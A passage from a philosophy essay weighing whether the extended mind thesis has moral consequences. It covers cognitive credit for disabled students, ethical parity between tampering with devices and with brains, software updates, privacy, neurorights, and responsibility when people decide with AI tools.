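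Inclusiveness also does not clearly distinguish the two views. An embedded theorist denies only that devices are parts of the people who use them. She can still welcome many ways of flourishing, including ways that depend on devices, and respect people's choices about which devices to use.

### A moral rule of thumb in place of a metaphysical claim

Cassinadri's general objection is that all these arguments get their moral conclusions from assumptions outside the extended view. In the seminar talk *A Critique of the ‘Extended Cognition Narrative’*, Cassinadri denied that either view has substantive moral content of its own. The better protection argument, for example, needs an assumption about who has full moral status, and the diminishment argument needs one about the value of independence. With different assumptions, the same view of the mind would have different moral implications.

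He therefore separates the claim that some tools are parts of minds from a moral heuristic that he calls the extended view in a narrower sense. Someone who follows the heuristic asks how much a resource matters to a person's thinking and life, regardless of whether it is inside or outside the body. She can conclude that taking Otto's notebook would seriously harm him without deciding whether the notebook is part of his mind. Levy accepts the extended mind thesis but had already conceded much of this, since he thinks embedded theorists can give outside resources equal protection.

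*Against Strong Ethical Parity* supports the objection with the example of replaceability. A tool that belongs to someone's cognitive system may be harder to replace than one they use now and then, and we may have more reason to protect things that are hard to replace. But it does not follow that belonging to a cognitive system is itself a reason for protection. If Otto kept an exact copy of his notebook at home, losing the original would matter much less, although it would have been just as much a part of his mind.

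A factual claim has moral consequences only when combined with a moral premise. The fact that a mushroom is poisonous does not by itself settle what a cook should do, but it matters a great deal given that he should not poison his guests. To show that the metaphysical claim makes no moral difference, Cassinadri has to show that no plausible moral premise depends on whether something is part of a person. He has a good case on protection and treatment, where how much a person would lose seems to be what matters.

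Farina and Lavazza answered him in a short reply the same year. They maintained that the extended view is still morally preferable because it is more inclusive and progressive. This argument helps only if those values favour the claim about what minds are made of and not just the heuristic, but the heuristic seems to serve them equally well. A supporter of the extended view would do better to look for a case in which it matters morally whether a contribution is a person's own.

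### Dana, Ava and Emma

Credit for a piece of thinking looks like such a case. King (2016), in *Learning Disability and the Extended Mind*, argues that the extended view gives a fairer account of what people with learning disabilities can do. She takes no position on what the mind is or where it is located, and claims only that there are good normative reasons to adopt the extended framework. Her argument could therefore stop at the fourth step of Farina and Lavazza's reasoning, although Cassinadri and Fasoli attribute the methodological assumption to her too.

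King's example is Dana, a student who cannot compare possible decisions in her head. When she lays them out in a graphic organiser, a diagram that displays the options, she decides as well as anyone. King argues that an embedded theorist must say that Dana does only as much thinking as her neurons do, so the more the diagram contributes, the less Dana does. King thinks this is wrong because assistive technologies help people do more. Students who have them also report feeling more confident and independent.

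Vold adopts the argument and puts it in terms of cognitive credit, the share of a piece of thinking that we count as a person's own work. She accepts that an embedded theorist can praise Dana as a competent user of tools, but holds that only the extended view lets us praise her as a thinker. She supports this with King's comparison to a runner who tires after a few miles barefoot but can go much further in good shoes. We naturally say that the shoes made her a better runner, not just a better user of shoes. But nobody thinks that the shoes are part of the runner. If the runner still deserves credit for the extra miles, then Dana can deserve credit for her decisions even if the diagram is not part of her mind.

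Cassinadri and Fasoli direct their fullest criticism at King and Vold, not at Farina and Lavazza. They accept that the embedded view often gives a tool user less cognitive credit, but they deny that this marginalises her or that cognitive credit is all that matters in education. They introduce two colleagues of Dana's with the same disability:

| | What she uses | Cassinadri and Fasoli's assessment |
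|---|---|---|
| Dana | A graphic organiser, which she fills in, updates and interprets | She does much of the thinking and shows skill in using the tool |
| Ava | ChatGPT, to which she hands over her planning and decisions completely | She does very little of the thinking, though she knows when to seek help |
| Emma | Nothing, because she does not acknowledge her difficulties | She does all of the thinking, with poor results |

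Emma earns the most cognitive credit, but a teacher should not hold her up as a model. She lacks metacognition, which here means awareness of the resources available to her, inside and outside her head, and the ability to use them well. Cassinadri and Fasoli compare her with pilots and surgeons who rely on memory when they could use a checklist. They deserve more credit for remembering the procedure but run a higher risk of error. An embedded theorist can praise Dana for using her diagram skilfully and for recognising that she needs it.

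Ava's case is meant to show that the extended view gives people too much credit. If Dana's diagram is part of her mind because she relies on it closely, then Ava's software could be part of hers, and the two would deserve equal credit for equally good decisions. Cassinadri and Fasoli find this hard to believe. By the same reasoning, a teacher could not give more credit to a student who multiplies on paper than to one who uses a digital device, or accuse the second student of cheating.

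A defender of extended cognition has two replies. She can deny that the software is part of Ava's mind, for instance because Ava has never consciously endorsed the information behind its answers, as Clark and Chalmers's fourth condition requires. Cassinadri and Fasoli acknowledge that many extended theorists set clear conditions, but complain that King and Vold do not. The defender can instead accept that the software is part of Ava's mind and still ask which part of that mind produced the answer. We already do this with brains when we give a student less credit for remembering an answer from last year's test than for working one out, though both come from her own head.

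The second reply makes the extended view more plausible but weakens King's argument. If credit depends on how a person reached an answer, showing that a tool is part of her mind does not settle how much credit she deserves. The reply also helps answer Cassinadri and Fasoli's further complaint that the extended view leaves disabled people less able to understand their own situation because it merges person and tool into one undivided system. Dana has good reason to want an account of what she does in her thinking, what the diagram does and what would happen without it. An extended theorist can provide one, but only by drawing the same distinctions between Dana and her diagram that an embedded theorist would.

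## Responsibility and interference when people think with technology

Cassinadri found two more moral arguments in Farina and Lavazza's paper. Cassinadri and Fasoli call them the argument from extended agency and autonomy, which concerns what people do with their tools, and the argument from legitimate interventions, which concerns what others may do to those tools.

The argument from extended agency is presumably that the extended view lets us see people who rely on tools as acting for themselves. Otto needs his notebook to get to the museum, but if the notebook is part of him, he gets there without outside help. Cassinadri objects that moral arguments for the extended view assume a problematic conception of agency. Here the assumption seems to be that an action is fully someone's own only if everything it depends on lies within him. Cassinadri and Fasoli hold that everyone depends on other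 people and on tools. If so, Otto's trip is his own even if the notebook is only a tool. The argument from extended agency also leaves open who is to blame when someone does wrong with a tool, so it is not a theory of responsibility.

The argument from legitimate interventions is presumably that the extended view helps us tell acceptable from unacceptable ways of changing how someone thinks. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, rewriting it without his consent is wrong for the same reason as tampering with his brain. Cassinadri answers that his moral heuristic, which he also calls a "moral veil of metabolic ignorance", is enough to judge such cases. Suppose a nurse wants to switch off a patient's memory aid overnight. She needs to know what he couldn't do without it, whether he agrees, and whether she can reverse the change, just as she would if the aid were an implant.

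### Ethical parity

Levy had already compared interference with tools and interference with brains in 2007. Ethical parity is the claim that interfering with a person's external cognitive resources can matter morally as much as interfering with the brain. In *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs quotes two versions of this claim from Levy. The strong version relies on extended cognition. Because the mind extends into the environment, altering the props a person thinks with is ethically on a par with altering her brain, other things being equal. The weak version, which leaves open where the mind ends, is that the two are on a par to the extent that our reasons for objecting to changes in the brain also apply to changes outside it.

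Parity can be used to argue that interfering with the brain is less worrying than it seems, or that interfering with things outside it is more worrying. Levy used it partly for the first purpose, to question whether drugs and brain stimulation differ fundamentally from older ways of changing minds, such as psychotherapy. Carter and Palermos used it for the second in a 2016 paper on whether having your computer compromised is a personal assault. Clowes and colleagues report their view that a device which has become part of someone's mind deserves the same moral and legal protection as part of the brain. On this view, deliberately destroying such a phone could be as abhorrent as a neurological assault, and searching it without permission would violate the owner's mental privacy. Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023) likewise suggests that how the law protects devices may depend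 entirely on whether they are parts of us.

An embedded theorist can agree that the price of a phone is a poor measure of what its owner has lost. Stealing a wheelchair is worse than stealing a bicycle of the same value, because the wheelchair's owner may be unable to leave the house without it. We can accept this without believing that the wheelchair is part of her body.

Heinrichs argues that strong parity does not follow from extended cognition alone. It also requires the premise that everything that contributes to the workings of a mind has the same moral value, which he thinks is false. For example, a special gaming mouse might let an older player rotate shapes on a screen as quickly as a well-trained younger player does with ordinary equipment. Nobody would give the mouse the same moral value as the player's brain tissue, and implanting it would hardly change that.

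He also argues that any tool's value is derivative. Otto's notebook matters morally only because of Otto, who would matter without it. This seems true, but it may not distinguish notebooks from brains. We have no moral obligations to brain tissue in a laboratory jar either, so parts of the brain also seem to get their value from the person they belong to.

Heinrichs has a better reason for treating devices and brains differently, because we protect people's bodies as well as their thinking. He imagines a hearing implant, fitted in childhood, that nobody can replace later. Tampering with it would harm its owner as much as tampering with a natural inner ear. He allows that an irreplaceable and closely integrated device could become nearly on a par with the brain, but the brain would keep the extra protection owed to a part of the human body. Someone who smashes a phone may do terrible harm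 to its owner's thinking without touching her. Carter and Palermos can call this an assault on her mind, but it doesn't violate her body, which is part of what makes a physical assault wrong. Heinrichs accepts weak parity, which survives this objection.

### Altered notebooks and software updates

Strong parity would be difficult to apply to software. Clowes and colleagues imagine an intruder who changes "53rd Street" to "43rd Street" in Otto's notebook while he sleeps. On the extended view, the intruder has directly changed one of Otto's beliefs. On the embedded view, he has arranged for Otto to acquire a false one. Either way, the intruder has deceived Otto. They compare this with a manufacturer that finds a bug causing its app to give wrong answers about women's basketball, and fixes it without asking the users. If the app is part of the users' minds, the fix also changes their beliefs,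 but they would have more reason to complain if the manufacturer did nothing.

Vold and Hernández-Orallo hold that, on a strict reading of the extended mind thesis, modifying a device that extends someone's mind is comparable to modifying a brain and requires informed consent. Yet a user who refuses an update may be left with an app that no longer works or that hackers can break into. Updates can also do harm without changing any information. If a company moves the functions of a complicated app to new menus, someone who spent weeks learning the old ones may suddenly be much worse at her work.

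A harder example is an app for people with Alzheimer's disease. A few patients come to depend on the prototype, and the company then drops it because it cannot afford both the prototype and a different version that could help millions. If the prototype were morally equivalent to brain tissue, dropping it would be like damaging a few patients' brains to pay for other people's treatment, which almost nobody would allow. The company surely has some duty to the first patients, but it seems to depend on what they will lose, what the company promised them and whether it can offer a substitute. Under weak parity, these are the questions to ask. Weak parity also explains the difference between the intruder and the manufacturer, since we object to secret changes in the brain mainly because they deceive people or serve someone else's purposes, and fixing a bug does neither.

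Privacy raises a similar problem. If Otto keeps his notes online, anyone who reads them can learn what he believes, and on the extended view this is a way of reading his mind. Palermos therefore proposes that only the person whose mind extends into a data store should have access to it. But Clowes and colleagues point out that to follow this rule, a company would have to know which files were parts of its customers' minds. To find out, it would have to watch how customers used their files, which is the kind of intrusion the rule was meant to prevent. Protecting all private files would avoid the problem.

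### Rights over the mind

In *The ‘NeuroGate’*, Lavazza (2024) has since addressed interference directly. He discusses brain-machine interfaces, which connect brains to computers, and neuromorphic computing, which models hardware on the nervous system. He imagines a complete integration of person and computer and expects something like it soon. He argues that this scenario supports the extended mind thesis but also threatens people's mental integrity and privacy. He therefore discusses protecting both with neurorights, which are rights over one's own brain and mind.

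The support for the extended view now comes from technology rather than moral preference, but this does not clearly end the stalemate. An embedded theorist could accept that a device wired into the brain was part of the mind, much as a graft of new tissue would be, and still deny that a notebook or phone ever is. The moral emphasis has also changed, because in 2022 Farina and Lavazza recommended the extended view as progressive and inclusive, whereas here extending the mind is also a source of danger.

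Extended cognition also makes neurorights harder to define. In *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want ...*, a paper on the threats neurotechnology poses, Inglese and Lavazza (2021) noted that the cognitive boundary between a human being and a machine may be hard to draw. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (2024) argues that, on the extended view, a right to mental integrity would cover much more than the brain. Brain devices would then no longer be a uniquely serious threat to the right, because people can interfere with minds in many other ways. The right might even protect some of the devices.

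If a right protects whatever is part of the mind, this is a real difference between the views. Such a right supplies the kind of moral premise that Cassinadri needs to rule out. He could reply that we should decide what a right covers by asking what people need protection from, and that lawmakers could protect essential devices whether or not they are parts of minds. The *Review of Cyborg Rights*, which discusses Palermos's book on the subject, raises the worry that his approach could treat our thoughts too much like our devices. A court might reasonably let the police search a phone when it would never let them search a suspect's brain.

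### Janet and Anna

The choice between the views might also affect who is responsible for what people do with technology. Clowes and colleagues imagine Janet, a recruitment consultant who uses an AI system to assess candidates and relies on it so closely that it meets the conditions for cognitive extension. The system turns out to be biased by gender or ethnicity. On the embedded view, they suggest, the developer seems responsible, because Janet was using opaque software as a mere tool. On the extended view, Janet's own cognitive system made the decisions, and we normally hold people responsible for such decisions.

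They compare Janet with Anna, an architect who works with computer-aided design software. We would credit Anna's designs to her and not to the software's maker, because she is skilled with the program and controls the flow of information between it and herself. But these reasons hold even if the software is not part of Anna's mind. We credit a violinist and not the violin maker for a performance without first settling where the violinist's mind ends. Anna also has a kind of control that Janet may lack, because she can alter a drawing until it is what she wants. Janet may see only a score and not know how the system reached it.

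Neither view implies the verdict that Clowes and colleagues associate with it. On the embedded view, Janet can still be to blame, just as a driver is to blame for an accident if he knew his brakes were faulty. On the extended view, she can be innocent. A man who has his first seizure at the wheel is not to blame for the crash, even though its cause was in his own brain. The developer can also be to blame on the extended view. Someone who secretly drugs a judge is responsible for the unjust sentences that follow, even though the judge's brain produced them.

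To divide the blame, we need to know what Janet and the developer knew, could have found out, and could have changed. If the developer hid the bias and Janet could not have detected it, the developer is responsible. If the developer warned her that the system was unreliable for some groups and she used it for them anyway, she is at least negligent. If the developer skipped the usual tests and Janet ignored an obvious pattern in the results, they share the blame. These judgements are the same whether or not the system is part of Janet's mind.

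Clark and Chalmers require a person to endorse automatically what a resource provides before it counts as part of their mind. Automatic endorsement is harmless when Otto looks up a museum, but Janet's decisions as a recruiter affect other people's livelihoods, so she ought to check them. The trust that would make the system part of her mind could therefore also make her negligent. An embedded theorist can criticise her for this trust too.

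The two views might still differ about Janet's character. If the system is part of her mind, perhaps she has a bias of her own, like someone with an unconscious prejudice. On the embedded view, she may be a fair-minded person who used a biased tool. The difference could affect whether we think worse of her, even if it does not affect whom we blame for the decisions. However, a defender of extended cognition can deny that the bias is Janet's own attitude, since she never consciously endorsed it and a process can contribute to her thinking without expressing what she values.

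### When a device changes the agent

Janet was capable of taking responsibility before she used the software. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) ask whether a device could give someone that capability or take it away. They discuss AI-extenders, which use AI to do a substantial part of their users' thinking. On the account they adopt, a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate in light of moral reasons, and be moved to act by that deliberation. Their examples are imaginary, though much of the technology already exists.

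One character, Riku, cannot read other people's emotions. He often fails to notice that he has upset someone, so he cannot consider what to do about it. A helmet that recognises emotions from faces, movements and voices lets him do so, and he becomes responsible for how he behaves in situations where he used to have an excuse. Reko, by contrast, starts using an assistant to plan his work, his children's activities and his messages to friends, and in time the device makes his choices for him. A third man, Jari, buys a memory enhancer that sometimes gives him vivid memories of things that never happened, and he begins to base moral decisions on them.

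Telakivi and colleagues notice that we are inclined to count Riku's helmet as part of the agent, but to regard Reko as an agent whose device gets in his way. They explain this by distinguishing what makes up a cognitive system from what makes up an agent. Both devices might be parts of their users' cognitive systems, but only Riku's provides a capacity that makes its user a moral agent.

The separation is useful because a device could then be part of someone's cognitive system without that person being responsible for its results. It is less clear that the helmet has to be part of Riku as an agent. A short-sighted woman may be fit to drive only when she wears her glasses, but we hold her responsible for her driving because she can see, not because the glasses are part of her. Reko's assistant also helped him at first. If a device is part of the agent only while it supports his agency, the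 assistant stopped being part of Reko when it began to control him, even though he relied on it more than ever. It seems simpler to say that he lost control of it.

Telakivi and colleagues think the boundary might still matter for praise. They describe Ilari, a young athlete with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who sometimes bullies his teammates when he is anxious. A smartwatch now warns him of an approaching anxiety attack and suggests ways to calm down. He behaves much better, but with less effort, so it is unclear whether he deserves as much praise as he did for his earlier, rarer successes. They suggest that the answer may depend on whether the watch is part of him. But the same question would arise if Ilari became calmer as he grew older, when the whole change would be within him, so the puzzle comes from the reduced effort.

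### Generative AI and the later debate

Few of these later writers discuss Farina and Lavazza's argument. Cassinadri examined it closely, both alone and with Fasoli. Telakivi and colleagues cite the 2022 paper once, among works on whether moral considerations can decide what belongs to a cognitive agent. Clowes and colleagues compare the ethics of the two views without discussing Farina and Lavazza.

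In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark writes that it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems, and that recognising this should change how we think about the threats and promises of AI. Farina and Lavazza's companion paper similarly describes human beings as toolmakers. This view may make people less afraid of thinking with AI, but it does not establish who should be held responsible for the results.

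Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose a category between intended creation, which a person directs from within, and extended processes, which bring in outside resources. Suppose a manager is writing a reference for a former employee and accepts a program's suggested ending for each sentence. The letter comes out harsher than she intended, but she chose every suggestion and could have read the letter before sending it. The employee's complaint seems to depend much less on whether the program was part of the manager's mind than on whether she read what she signed.
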